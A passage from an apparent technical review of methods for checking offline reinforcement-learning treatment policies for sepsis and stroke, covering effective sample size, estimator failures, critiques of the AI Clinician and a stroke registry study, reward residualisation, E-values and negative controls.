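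A trial of when to start vasopressin would give more direct evidence. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic (VASSPR) Cluster-Crossover Randomized Trial* describes one in 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho. The hospitals switch at random between recommending vasopressin once the dose of other blood-pressure drugs reaches the equivalent of 0.1 micrograms of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute and recommending it once the dose reaches 0.4. The main outcome is death within 28 days, so the trial can show whether starting earlier saves lives, without anyone having to record when the abscess was drained. It cannot test whether the OVISS rule beats a fixed threshold, because the rule also takes organ failure, lactate and time since onset into account.

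## Checking whether the logged decisions can support the estimate

A protocol specifies the comparison an estimate should make. The next check is whether the logged decisions match the evaluated policy's recommendations often enough to estimate how patients fare under it. An estimate that depends on a handful of patients is nearly worthless, even if the records contain every confounder.

### Overlap

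Overlap has to hold in each situation separately. A log may include thousands of high doses of vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) and still offer no evidence about high doses in patients whose blood pressure is normal.

Alif, Mustari and Afrin (2026), in *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?*, measured the gaps in the data behind ICU-Sepsis, a simulator for comparing treatment policies. Its developers built it from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care stays in Boston. It has 713 patient states and 25 treatments, each a combination of a fluid dose and a vasopressor dose. Only 2,238 of the 17,825 pairings of state and treatment occurred more than 20 times in the records, and the developers had to make up the outcomes for the rest. If the rare treatments work like the average of the common ones, 78% of patients survive under a policy that chooses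 treatments at random, but if the rare treatments always kill, under 1% survive. Survival under the doctors' own policy drops from 78% to 42%, because doctors sometimes choose rare treatments too.

Alif and colleagues give each policy a range of values and count one policy as better than another only if the lowest value in its range is above the highest value in the other's. Of the comparisons that involve rare treatments, 6.6% pass this test. If the losing policy's rare treatments are assumed to be no better than the common ones, 46.3% pass, but this assumption cannot be confirmed from the records.

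### Effective sample size

The effective sample size (ESS) is the number of equally weighted patients who would give roughly the same precision as the weighted ones:

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The ESS is $n$ if all $n$ patients have the same weight, and close to 1 if one patient has nearly all the weight.

The number of usable records falls quickly as the sequence of decisions gets longer. Suppose a policy recommends a single action at each of ten steps, and the doctor has a 50% chance of taking it each time. A record has a non-zero weight only if the doctor matched the policy at all ten steps, and the probability of that is 1 in 1,024. Of 10,000 records, about 10 carry any weight. If two of those ten patients died, the estimated death rate is 20%, with a 95% interval from about 3% to 56%. For 1,000 of the records to carry weight, doctors would have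 to agree with the policy 79% of the time at every step.

Real data can also leave few patients to support the estimate. When Gottesman and colleagues evaluated a learned sepsis policy on 3,855 patients, an average of only 25 had a non-zero weight. Those patients also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 four-hour steps, compared with 13 for the whole group. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action left only 167 patients with a non-zero weight. Rhee's stroke registry had a similar problem, with an effective sample size of 94 out of 44,894 patients.

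A large ESS does not show that an estimate is unconfounded. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, the analysis that omits severity gives all 500 treated patients the same weight, so the ESS for "treat all" is 500. Including severity corrects the estimate but makes the weights unequal, which lowers the ESS to 320.

### Five ways to estimate a policy's value

| Method | What it needs | How failure shows |
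|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | Correct propensities and overlap | Wild or impossible values |
| Weighted importance weighting | The same, and enough effective patients | A plausible value with a tiny ESS |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | A regression that holds for actions doctors rarely took | Often no visible sign |
| Doubly robust estimation | Overlap, and either correct propensities or a correct regression | A correction that depends on very few patients |
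| The learner's own value estimate | A correct model of how patients respond | Values better than if everyone survived |

All five also need the log to contain every confounder. If severity is missing from the log in the 1,000-patient example, all five give the same wrong answer for "treat all".

Plain importance weighting at least fails conspicuously. On a scale from −100 to +100, Gottesman and colleagues got values that were wrong by many orders of magnitude. The weighted form divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients:

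$$\hat V = \frac{\sum_i w_i Y_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The weighted estimate accepts some bias in exchange for lower variance. Because it is an average of observed outcomes, it always looks plausible, even when it depends on very few patients. If one patient has all the weight, the estimate is that patient's outcome, and in most datasets that patient probably survived. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) used data in which 94% of patients survived. Among its best-scoring candidate policies, the weighted estimate was close to the maximum of 100 when the effective sample size (ESS) was small, and declined as the ESS grew.

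Fitted Q-evaluation can use every record, but it has to extrapolate to actions that doctors rarely took, and its intervals may not reflect this. Sun and Tang's 95% intervals for fitted Q-evaluation do not measure the risk that the regression is wrong. They are all less than half a point wide on a 100-point scale, and several do not contain their own estimate. One policy, for example, scores 94.38 with an interval from 94.69 to 94.90.

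Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021) note in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* that the correction in doubly robust estimation still depends on the effective sample size (ESS). With an ESS of 2, the method amounts to a regression corrected with about two patients' worth of data.

The least trustworthy estimate of a policy's value is the one produced by the algorithm that learned the policy. The algorithm picks the actions with the highest predicted value, so it tends to pick actions whose value it has overestimated. Gottesman and colleagues report such an estimate of about 70, on a scale where 50 already meant that no one died, because later outcomes were discounted. To reach 70, the policy would also have had to cut the average stay by more than half.

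### The AI Clinician

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, built their system from 17,083 admissions in MIMIC-III and tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other American hospitals. They divided up to 72 hours of each patient's record into four-hour steps. A clustering algorithm used 48 variables, including vital signs, laboratory results and earlier treatment, to assign each step to one of 750 states. The actions were 25 dose combinations of the same kind that ICU-Sepsis later used. The reward was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not, though the test hospitals had data only on deaths in hospital.

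The researchers counted how often patients moved from one state to another after each action, leaving out transitions seen fewer than five times. From these counts they calculated the policy with the highest expected reward. They repeated this with 500 different clusterings and kept the policy with the highest lower confidence bound on its value, estimated by weighted importance sampling.

To avoid weights of zero, they scored a softened policy, which follows the recommendation 99% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other 24 actions. This keeps every record in the calculation but raises the effective sample size only slightly. If doctors were equally likely to choose the recommended action and another one, the recommended action still gets about 2,400 times as much weight at each step.

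In the test hospitals, the median estimated value was 56.9 for the doctors and 84.5 for the AI policy. If we ignore the discount on later outcomes, a value of 84.5 would mean that about 8% of patients die, roughly half of the 16.4% who did. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of how clinicians respond to such advice, reports the claim as a potential fall in mortality from around 13% to around 5%. Either fall would be extraordinary, since Komorowski and colleagues note that every attempt to find a new sepsis treatment over the previous 10 to 15 years had failed to lower mortality.

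Their own checks also showed that the result was somewhat fragile. When they held the AI policy fixed and estimated the doctors' propensities in 500 different ways, the AI's lower bound exceeded the doctors' upper bound only 66% of the time.

### The dispute with Jeter and colleagues

The most detailed early criticism came from Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. The developers, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), replied within weeks in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. I think the critics have the better argument on the evaluation method, which matters most, but the developers are right on several points of fact.

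The critics' strongest point comes from a figure in the original article, which shows that a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 models. Komorowski and colleagues reply that the method scores such a policy only on patients who received no drugs, who were the healthiest. That explanation is right, but it supports the critics, because it means that the 750 states did not capture severity well enough for the weights to correct for it. Komorowski and colleagues also argue that their own policy escapes the problem because it gives more vasopressors than doctors do. But the patients whose treatment happens to match a policy can be unusually healthy even if the policy does not resemble "no treatment".

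Jeter and colleagues go too far when they say that the system learned to avoid treating very sick patients. Their main example is a patient for whom their own model recommended nothing during hours of low blood pressure. They had trained that model on 5,366 patients who all received both fluids and vasopressors. The developers rightly answer that this was a different system and a different group of patients. In the test hospitals, the developers' system would have given vasopressors 30% of the time, compared with 17% for the doctors.

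The developers also have the better argument about the test data and the choice of reward. Jeter and colleagues calculated an implausible sepsis rate of 83.5% in the test database because they left out some 900,000 patients without signs of infection. Including those patients lowers the rate to about 10%. Jeter and colleagues also wanted to reward the system for restoring blood pressure. But patients care about survival, and Komorowski and colleagues cite trials in which higher blood pressure targets did not improve it.

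The critics are right about the four-hour steps, which blur the order of events as the hourly blocks in OVISS do, but over a longer period. The developers concede that four hours is "quite coarse".

A later replication found evidence against the developers' claim that the system recommended only fairly common treatments. They had based this claim on the 513 of 750 states in which doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time. *Trajectory Inspection* (Ji, Oberst and colleagues, 2020) reran the published code and examined the 100 states where doctors had chosen it least often. In those states, doctors had given the recommended treatment in an average of 6.4 cases. In one state, all six patients who received the recommended treatment survived, as did 148 of the 161 who received the usual one. If both treatments had the same survival rate, all six patients would still survive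 about 60% of the time.

The developers had also shown that their model reproduced the average death rate and length of stay. Ji and colleagues found that the model fit poorly despite matching these averages, with too many simulated stays ending early. Doctors normally wean patients off vasopressors before they leave intensive care, but under the AI policy 53% of simulated survivors left while still on these drugs, compared with 5% of real survivors.

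### Why low mortality among matching patients proves little

As a second piece of evidence, Komorowski and colleagues reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors gave the dose the system recommended, and that it rose as the gap between the given and recommended doses grew. But a useless system can produce the same pattern, because the gap tends to grow with the severity of illness.

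Suppose a drug has no effect and a system recommends the same low dose for everyone. Of 800 mildly ill patients, 10% die, and of 200 severely ill patients, 50% die. Doctors give the low dose to 700 of the mild patients and 50 of the severe ones, and higher doses to the rest. Among patients whose dose matched the recommendation, 95 of 750 die (13%). Among the others, 85 of 250 die (34%). The system appears to save lives only because doctors tend to give higher doses to sicker patients.

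Patients who get much less than the recommended dose can also have high mortality because they were already very ill. A large shortfall is possible only if the system recommends a large dose, which it tends to do for patients who look very ill.

Gottesman and colleagues drew the same kind of plot for a learned policy, a no-treatment policy and a random one, and all three were U-shaped. Most doses were small compared with the largest ones, so the gap between the recommended dose and the dose the doctor gave was close to the doctor's dose, almost regardless of the recommendation. The developers point out that their own plot is also flawed because it averages the gap over a patient's stay, so someone who received a litre more fluid than recommended and later a litre less counts as a perfect match.

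### Sepsis studies from 2025 and 2026

Nearly all later work on sepsis copied the four-hour steps. Sun and Tang tested that choice on 18,377 intensive-care stays. They trained policies with steps of one, two, four and eight hours and evaluated each policy at all four step sizes. In the more stable of their two training methods, policies with one- or two-hour steps did best overall. But shorter steps mean more decisions, so a policy has more chances to differ from what the doctors did. For these policies, the ESS was above 300 with eight-hour steps and at most 50 with one-hour steps, in a test set of about 2,750 stays. Shortening the steps therefore addresses one of Jeter and colleagues' objections but leaves fewer patients to support the estimate.

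The apparent gains were also small. With the usual four-hour evaluation, the four policies scored between 94.4 and 94.9, compared with 94.1 for the doctors, and every interval included the doctors' score.

Language models have not solved the problem either. Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, trained a small language model to imitate doctors' choices among 25 treatments. The system samples eight suggestions from this model, and a separate model picks the one with the best predicted outcome. On a scale from −1 to +1, the doubly robust estimate for the system was 0.214 higher than for the doctors (95% interval 0.091 to 0.300).

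The effective sample size for that estimate was 1.9 out of 500 patients, and a single patient had two-thirds of the total weight. The researchers also had to cap 47% of the probability ratios. They are somewhat reassured that the doubly robust estimate and fitted Q-evaluation agree, but acknowledge that both use the same regression. With such a small effective sample size, the agreement is weak evidence. The researchers also held the fitted models fixed when they calculated the interval, so it leaves out any error in those models.

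Even a model that only imitated doctors had an effective sample size (ESS) of 2.5, because small differences in probability multiply over a hospital stay. At a second hospital, Pei and colleagues blended each policy with the doctors' estimated behaviour until the ESS was acceptable. Blending is sensible, but it changes the policy being evaluated. After blending, the interval for the difference from the doctors included zero.

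### Prospective tests

Komorowski and colleagues said from the start that the AI Clinician needed testing in clinical trials. *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression* (2026), a review of sepsis treatment, still lists prospective evaluation as a requirement for deploying such systems.

The follow-up work has mostly examined safety and doctors' reactions. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) assessed the AI Clinician against four clinical hazards. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* showed doctors the AI Clinician's dose suggestions for 24 patient scenarios. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, doctors treated six simulated patients while receiving safe and unsafe recommendations. *Indirect Influences of Artificial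 Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) used expert ratings to score the choices that critical care doctors made with AI advice. These experiments can show whether advice changes prescriptions, but none measured whether patients lived longer.

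## Checking whether the reward measures severity instead of benefit

In medicine, a policy's reward usually comes from patient outcomes, which often depend more on how ill patients were at the start than on which of several similar drugs they received. In the stroke registry study, Rhee argues that such a reward can make a learned policy look better than doctors when it is not. Rhee is right to doubt the policy, but the explanation is wrong. With a better explanation, the same calculation becomes a useful test.

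### The stroke registry study

Rhee used a Korean registry of 129,033 admissions for ischaemic stroke, in which a blocked artery cuts off blood to part of the brain. The main analysis covers 44,894 patients admitted after national guidelines changed in 2018. Each record contains two decisions, one in the acute phase and one at discharge, both with the same six options. The options combine antiplatelet drugs and anticoagulants, which prevent clots in different ways, with statins, which lower cholesterol.

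| Treatment at discharge | Share of patients |
|---|---|
| Two antiplatelet drugs | 58.9% |
| Anticoagulant and statin | 16.2% |
| Antiplatelet drug and statin | 15.1% |
| None of these | 5.6% |
| Anticoagulant alone | 2.5% |
| One antiplatelet drug | 1.7% |

The reward is based on disability after three months, measured on a scale from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). Rhee divides the score by six and reverses its sign, so each additional point of disability lowers the reward by 0.167. Conservative Q-learning produces the policy, and fitted Q-evaluation estimates its gain over the doctors.

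Rhee then changed the reward. One version adds a penalty if the patient deteriorates soon after the stroke. Others subtract each patient's predicted prognosis, a step known as residualisation. The predictions come from a model that uses 743 features, excluding treatments, and explains 70% of the variation in disability.

| Reward | Estimated gain over doctors | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Disability at three months | +0.0069 | 0.048 |
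| The same, with a penalty for early deterioration | +0.0101 | 0.0002 |
| Disability minus predicted prognosis | +0.0033 | 0.132 |
| Disability and penalty, both minus prognosis | +0.0025 | 0.291 |
| Disability at one year (35,744 patients) | +0.0133 | 0.001 |
| Disability at one year minus prognosis | −0.0004 | 0.843 |

These gains are tiny. The first is equivalent to one patient in 24 improving by one point. It was also not robust, even before Rhee subtracted anything. None of the nine configurations in an initial screen, which covered five families of algorithms, reliably beat the doctors. A run on 116,215 admissions from the full registry gave +0.0024 (p = 0.235). Rhee tried 14 reward designs, and the +0.0069 is not significant after correcting for that many attempts.

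The effective sample size was 94, or 0.21% of the patients, so importance weighting could not help. The largest weight was about 10¹⁵, so the propensity model must have given one patient's actual pair of prescriptions a probability of at most about one in 10¹⁵. The learning algorithm's own value estimates were no better, since they were 5 to 131 times as large as those from fitted Q-evaluation.

That left fitted Q-evaluation, which Rhee calls the least problematic option. Tang and Wiens (2021), in *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that it ranked sepsis policies better than the other methods they tried. But a method can rank policies well without accurately estimating a gain as small as 0.007. For the original reward, a doubly robust estimate differed from the fitted Q-evaluation estimate by 0.055, about eight times the supposed gain.

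### Rhee's explanation

Rhee attributes the positive results to "reward-embedded confounding", meaning that disability at three months reflects the initial severity of the stroke as well as the benefit of treatment, and that severity makes the learned policy look good. To locate the confounding, Rhee ran a 2×2 experiment that subtracted prognosis from the disability score, the deterioration penalty, both or neither.

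| | Penalty left as it was | Prognosis subtracted from penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Disability left as it was | +0.0101 | about +0.006 |
| Prognosis subtracted from disability | −0.0065 | +0.0025 |

(The +0.006 follows from the average effects that Rhee reports.) Subtracting prognosis from disability alone lowers the estimate by 0.0167, which Rhee describes as 218.6% of the overall fall from +0.0101 to +0.0025. This step therefore lowers the estimate by more than the overall fall, and the resulting policy seems significantly worse than the doctors, with an interval from −0.0111 to −0.0019. If the subtraction had only removed a bias from a policy with no benefit, the result should have been close to zero.

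### Why the true difference cannot change

Let $R$ be a patient's total reward, $X_0$ the patient's state before the first decision, and $g$ any function of that state. For any policy $\pi$,

$$V_g(\pi) = E_\pi[R - g(X_0)] = V(\pi) - E[g(X_0)]$$

$$V_g(\pi_e) - V_g(\pi_b) = V(\pi_e) - V(\pi_b)$$

The term $E[g(X_0)]$ is the same for both policies because neither can affect what happened before its first decision. It therefore cancels, however well $g$ predicts the outcome. With a fixed number of decisions, discounting multiplies the term by the same constant for both policies, so it still cancels.

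In the example of 1,000 patients, 42% of severe patients and 18% of mild patients died. Subtracting the death rate for each patient's severity group from that patient's outcome changes the true value of "treat all" from 25% to −5% and of "treat none" from 35% to 5%, but the difference between them is still ten points. A reward that mostly measures severity therefore does not bias a comparison of two policies on the same patients.

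Reinforcement learning researchers routinely use this fact. *KL for a KL* (2026), a paper on training language models, explains that subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the chosen action leaves the expected value of the training signal unchanged and can make the signal less noisy.

Subtracting a function of a later state is riskier, because earlier treatment may have changed that state. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a safe form, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward at each step, where $s$ and $s'$ are the current and next states. If $\Phi$ is zero in the final state, the discounted terms add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state.

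### Why Rhee's estimates changed

One reason is that Rhee was comparing different policies. The effective sample size rose from 0.21% to 2.5% when the reward changed, and Rhee attributes the higher figure to the policy trained on the new reward. Changing the reward alone could not have raised the effective sample size, because importance weights depend only on the action probabilities of the evaluated policy and the policy that generated the data. Subtracting $g$ leaves the ranking of all policies unchanged, so in theory the best policy is the same under both rewards, but a learning algorithm with limited data can end up with a different policy under each.

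Chance may explain some of the changes. If the estimates of +0.0069 and +0.0033 were independent, random variation would produce a gap that large about a third of the time. The drops in the one-year analysis and the 2×2 experiment are too large for chance to explain.

The regression used in the evaluation can also produce something like confounding, even when the data contain every confounder, as Hahn, Murray and Carvalho (2017) show in *Bayesian regression tree models for causal inference*. Flexible models penalise complex patterns to avoid fitting noise. If doctors mostly treat patients with a poor prognosis, a single split on treatment can replace many splits on patient characteristics, and the estimated treatment effect then includes some of the effect of prognosis. In one simulation with a true effect of −1, a standard tree model had a bias of 0.27, and its 95% intervals contained the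 truth only 65% of the time. Adding an estimated propensity as an input cut the bias to 0.14 and raised the coverage to 95%.

A cross-check in Rhee's paper shows this more clearly than the main experiment. Rhee compared patients who received a statin at discharge with those who did not, fitting a separate outcome model to each group. The comparison involves no learned policy, so retraining cannot affect it, and the outcome models already used nearly all the features in the prognosis model. Subtracting prognosis should therefore have changed the estimated benefit almost not at all, but the estimate fell from 0.0355 to 0.0088, so at least one of those figures is badly wrong. Only 4,403 patients did not receive a statin, compared with 40,571 who did, so there was little data for fitting the smaller group's model.

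The lower figure is probably closer to the truth. Removing most of the variation due to prognosis leaves less of it for the outcome models to misestimate. Residualisation can therefore improve an estimate, but it does so by making the regression more accurate.

Finally, the prognosis model may contain confounders that the evaluation left out. Rhee's prognosis model used 743 features, while the policy's state used only 421. Suppose the 1,000-patient log records severity but the state omits it. The raw comparison then makes treatment look harmful by eight points. After subtracting 42% from the severe patients' outcomes and 18% from the mild patients', the average is −3.2 points for treated patients and +3.2 for untreated ones. Treatment then seems to reduce mortality by 6.4 points, which has the right sign and is much closer to the true ten. Residualisation does remove confounding in this case,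 but the confounding came from an incomplete state, and adding severity to the state would recover all ten points with or without the subtraction.

### Turning the calculation into a test

An auditor can make the check much more informative by holding both policies fixed. The auditor predicts prognosis from information available before the first decision, using different patients from those in the evaluation, then runs the same evaluation with and without subtracting that prediction from the reward. The true difference between the policies is the same in both runs, so any change in the estimated difference is error. If the two estimates differ by 0.014, at least one of them is wrong by 0.007 or more, so a claimed gain of 0.007 is very weak evidence of a real improvement.

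Running the test twice, first with a prognosis model that uses only features in the state and then with one that adds features from outside it, helps to locate the problem. If the estimate changes in the first run, that suggests a problem with the regression or random variation. If it changes only in the second, the state probably omits a recorded confounder. The auditor can also add the prognosis to the reward, or subtract twice the prognosis, since the true difference is the same in every version.

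Passing the test does not rule out hidden confounding. If the 1,000-patient log does not record severity, the prognosis model predicts a 30% risk for everyone. Subtracting 30 points from every outcome moves the estimate for "treat all" from 34% to 4% and for "treat none" from 26% to −4%. The gap is still eight points in the wrong direction, so the evaluation ranks the policies backwards even though it passes the test perfectly.

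### Over-adjustment

Subtracting prognosis can also remove some of the real benefit. The prognosis model learns from patients who have already received treatment, so if baseline features predict who gets treated, the predictions include part of the treatment's effect. In a simple comparison of treated and untreated patients, with the same effect for everyone, the surviving share is

$$1 - \frac{\text{Var}(e(X))}{\text{Var}(T)}$$

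where $T$ is 1 for treated patients and 0 for others, and $e(X)$ is the propensity of treatment. For the 1,000 patients this is 1 − 0.09/0.25 = 0.64, which is why 6.4 of the ten points survived.

For statins in the registry, Rhee calculates that at most 27% of the effect would disappear. A simulation with known effects gave similar losses of 24% to 26%. Correcting the +0.0033 gain for a 27% loss raises it to about +0.0045, which is still very small. The bound is pessimistic in one respect, because an evaluation that includes all the baseline features in its state need not lose any of the effect.

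But the bound assumes that the prognosis model uses no information from after treatment began, which Rhee's description leaves unclear. Rhee says that the features were available at admission, but also that a later step removed discharge severity, discharge disability and length of stay from the same list to form the policy's state. Rhee mentions no such step for the prognosis model. The description may be inaccurate, since the list also includes the treatments as inputs to a model that predicts treatment. A model with those inputs should have been almost perfect, and this one was far from it.

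The distinction matters because later measurements predict recovery much better. *Explainable machine learning for long-term outcome prediction in two-center stroke patients* compared severity scores from different days in 488 patients. It measured predictive accuracy by AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For disability at three months, the admission score had an AUC of 0.687 and the day-seven score had an AUC of 0.953. Combined admission data can predict better than the admission score alone. *Machine Learning-Based Three-Month Outcome Prediction in Acute Ischemic Stroke*, a study of 1,066 patients at a Korean hospital, reached 0.86 using only admission data. Explaining 70% of the variation is therefore a reason to check whether Rhee's model used later information, but not proof that it did.

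If the model did use discharge scores, subtracting its predictions would remove any benefit that had already appeared by discharge. The derivation above and the 27% bound would then no longer apply. Rhee's simulation would not reveal this problem because it added the treatment effect to the final outcome without changing the discharge scores.

### The E-value of 18.37

An E-value is the strength of association, as a risk ratio, that a hidden confounder would need with both the treatment and the outcome to explain away an estimate. Rhee reports an E-value of 18.37 for the gain of +0.0101. CRAN's *Examples from Sensitivity Analysis without Assumptions*, a guide to software for these calculations, gives 20.95 for a classic estimate that smoking raises the risk of lung cancer more than tenfold. A gain of a few hundredths of a point on a disability scale cannot be nearly as robust to hidden confounding.

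The E-value of 18.37 comes from a faulty conversion. Rhee divides the gain by its standard error, which gives about 2.2, and exponentiates the result to get a "risk ratio" of 9.4. But the 2.2 measures how precisely the study estimated the gain, and it would grow with the sample size even if the gain stayed the same. In Rhee's own alternative calculations, treating 5 of the repeated evaluation runs as independent instead of 3 raises the E-value to 35.79, and treating 15 as independent raises it to 302.43.

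VanderWeele and Ding (2017), who introduced the E-value in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, instead divide the difference by the standard deviation of the outcome, multiply by 0.91 and exponentiate to get an approximate risk ratio. Disability in the registry has a standard deviation of 1.7 points, or about 0.28 on the reward scale, so the risk ratio is about 1.03 and the E-value about 1.2. These figures are approximate because the reward also includes the deterioration penalty, but weak confounding would clearly be enough to explain the gain.

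Rhee acknowledges that the conversion is non-standard and probably produces too high an E-value, but still uses the result to argue that a high E-value can be falsely reassuring when the reward includes severity. The example does not support that argument, because the correct E-value is low and would have given readers reason to distrust the gain.

### The six-step checklist

Rhee turns the study's diagnostics into a checklist for other researchers. Most of the steps are sensible with some changes.

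| Rhee's step | Result in the stroke study | Suggested change |
|---|---|---|
| Report fitted Q-evaluation, and do not rely on the learner's own estimate if it is at least twice as large | 5 to 131 times as large | None |
| Require an effective sample size of at least 10% | 0.21% | Also consider the number of patients |
| Calculate an E-value | 18.37 | Use the standard conversion, which gives about 1.2 |
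| Subtract prognosis from the reward | Gain fell to +0.0025 | Hold both policies fixed |
| Compare with other causal methods | Smaller effects or none | Ask which confounders all the methods lack |
| Check whether subgroup results are stable | A pattern by severity remained, but one by hospital vanished | None |

The 10% threshold is hard to defend as a general rule, since 10% is ample in a dataset of 44,894 patients but not in one of 100. Rhee also applies the checklist to three published studies, including the AI Clinician, and finds that none reported fitted Q-evaluation or an equivalent. This criticism is a little unfair in the case of the AI Clinician, which was published a year before Le and colleagues introduced the method. Rhee developed the checklist from a single study and says the checklist still needs external validation.

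The stroke results come from one registry, mostly of specialist Korean hospitals that follow guidelines closely, so there may have been little for any policy to improve. The one-year analysis used the same registry, so it is not an independent replication. Rhee also excluded about 4,900 patients with no three-month score, whose strokes had been more severe on average. Rhee, the sole author, works for JLK, a medical AI company. A negative result about a medical AI policy does not obviously benefit the company, but outside researchers need the registry's approval to get the patient data and repeat the analysis.

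## Testing for hidden confounding with negative controls

A negative control can sometimes reveal a confounder that is missing from the log, which changing the reward cannot do. A negative control outcome is an outcome that the treatment cannot affect, and a negative control exposure is an exposure, such as a treatment, that cannot affect the outcome of interest. If an analysis finds an effect in either case, the analysis is biased or the finding is due to chance.

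Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen popularised the term "negative control" among epidemiologists in 2010. In *Negative controls and how to use them*, Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026) trace the idea to laboratory scientists, who often repeat an experiment without its key ingredient.

Many negative controls rely on the timing of events. *Sensitivity analysis for causality in observational studies for regulatory science* describes a comparison of COVID-19 vaccines in US veterans. Vaccines are not thought to affect infections in the first ten days, so if a method finds an effect in those days, its estimates for later days cannot be trusted. A webinar from the Sentinel Initiative, a US drug-safety programme, describes past outcomes and future exposures as widely available controls. For example, future air pollution cannot affect present health.

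### Two conditions for a valid control

Under the 2010 definition, a control must have no causal link to the treatment or outcome it is tested against. The same hidden confounders must also bias both the control comparison and the main one. Timing often shows that the first condition holds, but no data can confirm the second, and researchers rarely argue for it. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers that used negative controls, in which 43.5% did not specify the type of bias they were looking for and only 4.3% explained why the control should share it.

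Suppose the log of 1,000 patients omits severity but records whether each patient was in intensive care the month before. Of the severe patients, 40% had been in intensive care, compared with 10% of the mild ones. Doctors treated mostly severe patients, so 170 of the 500 treated patients (34%) had an earlier stay, compared with 80 of the 500 untreated patients (16%). These stays ended before treatment began, so treatment cannot have caused them, and the 18-point gap must come from the way doctors chose whom to treat.

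To run this test on a policy, an auditor replaces the reward with the earlier stay and repeats the evaluation. The correct answer is 25% for every policy, because no policy can affect the earlier stay. Importance weighting gives 34% for "treat all" and 16% for "treat none" when it leaves out severity, but 25% for both when it adjusts for severity.

The policy's state and the propensity model must exclude the earlier stay during the test, because otherwise the weights balance it automatically and the test always passes. Adding it back afterwards improves the main evaluation only slightly. Comparing only patients with the same history of intensive care reduces the treatment's apparent harm from 8 points to 6.5, but the treatment actually lowers mortality by 10 points.

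### Subtracting the bias

Subtracting the control's gap from the main estimate gives the true effect only when confounding shifts both by the same amount. It does in the example, where 8 − 18 = −10. If only 25% of the severe patients had an earlier stay, an earlier stay would track severity half as strongly. The control's gap would then be 9, and subtracting it would give −1, although the true effect would still be −10.

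| | Strong control | Weak control |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier stay, severe patients | 40% | 25% |
| Earlier stay, mild patients | 10% | 10% |
| Earlier stay, treated patients | 34% | 22% |
| Earlier stay, untreated patients | 16% | 13% |
| Gap between treated and untreated | 18 points | 9 points |
| Observed effect on mortality | +8 points | +8 points |
| Effect after subtraction | −10 points | −1 point |

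With the weak control, an auditor would conclude that the treatment does almost nothing. The assumption that separates the two cases is additive equi-confounding, as Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023), in *Negative controls*, call it:

$$E[Y(0) \mid A=1] - E[Y(0) \mid A=0] = E[Z \mid A=1] - E[Z \mid A=0]$$

Here $Z$ is the negative control outcome. The left side compares the death rates that treated and untreated patients would have had if nobody had received treatment. In the example these rates are 44% and 26%, a gap of 18 points. The strong control has the same gap because severe patients are 30 points more likely than mild ones both to have had an earlier stay and to die without treatment. For the weak control, the difference in earlier stays between severe and mild patients is only 15 points.

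An auditor cannot check the equation, because the 44% describes how treated patients would have fared without treatment. Penning de Vries and Groenwold consider the assumption especially doubtful when the control and the outcome are on different scales, such as a yes-or-no event and a blood pressure. They also note that weaker conditions can be enough to establish the direction of the bias. In the example, both controls correctly indicate that the records make the treatment look worse than it is, and that may be all an auditor can safely conclude from them.

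A different correction, the control outcome calibration approach, does not need similar scales. It assumes that among patients who would have had the same outcome without treatment, the control is unrelated to who got treated. That assumption fails here because half the severe patients survive even untreated, which makes death a poor guide to severity. Applied to the strong control, the formula implies that 266% of the treated patients would have died without treatment. That figure is impossible, so the error is obvious, whereas the −1 from the weak control looks reasonable.

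In simulations from *Identifiability and partial identification under spatial confounding in additive risk models* (2026), intervals based on simple subtraction missed the true effect far too often when the assumption linking the control to the outcome was severely violated. The paper's alternative method keeps only effects that are compatible with both the control and a separate limit on confounding. When the two conflict, it often returns no interval, which is more useful than a precise but wrong one.

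### When a control finds nothing

A control may show no gap because it is unrelated to the confounder. If 25% of both severe and mild patients had an earlier stay, the treated and untreated groups would have the same rate of earlier stays, but the bias in the death rates would still be 18 points.

A small sample can also hide a gap. With 100 patients instead of 1,000, the 95% interval around the weak control's nine-point gap would run from about −6 to +24, so an auditor might report no significant bias. Penning de Vries and Groenwold warn that ordinary power calculations do not solve this problem, because a small bias in the control can accompany a large one in the main estimate. Bots and colleagues advise deciding in advance what will count as a null result.

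Biases can also cancel. For example, doctors may treat severe patients more and frail patients less, and both groups may often have been in intensive care before. The two biases could then cancel for earlier stays but not for deaths.

The choice of negative control matters even more when a policy makes a sequence of decisions. An event from before admission can reflect how ill patients were on arrival, but it may be unrelated to a doctor's impression on day three that a patient is getting worse. A policy could therefore pass the test even if all of its apparent benefit came from confounding that arose later in the stay.

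A negative control test can fail because of measurement errors, missing data or the way patients entered the study, so a failed test does not prove hidden confounding.

### Placebo policies

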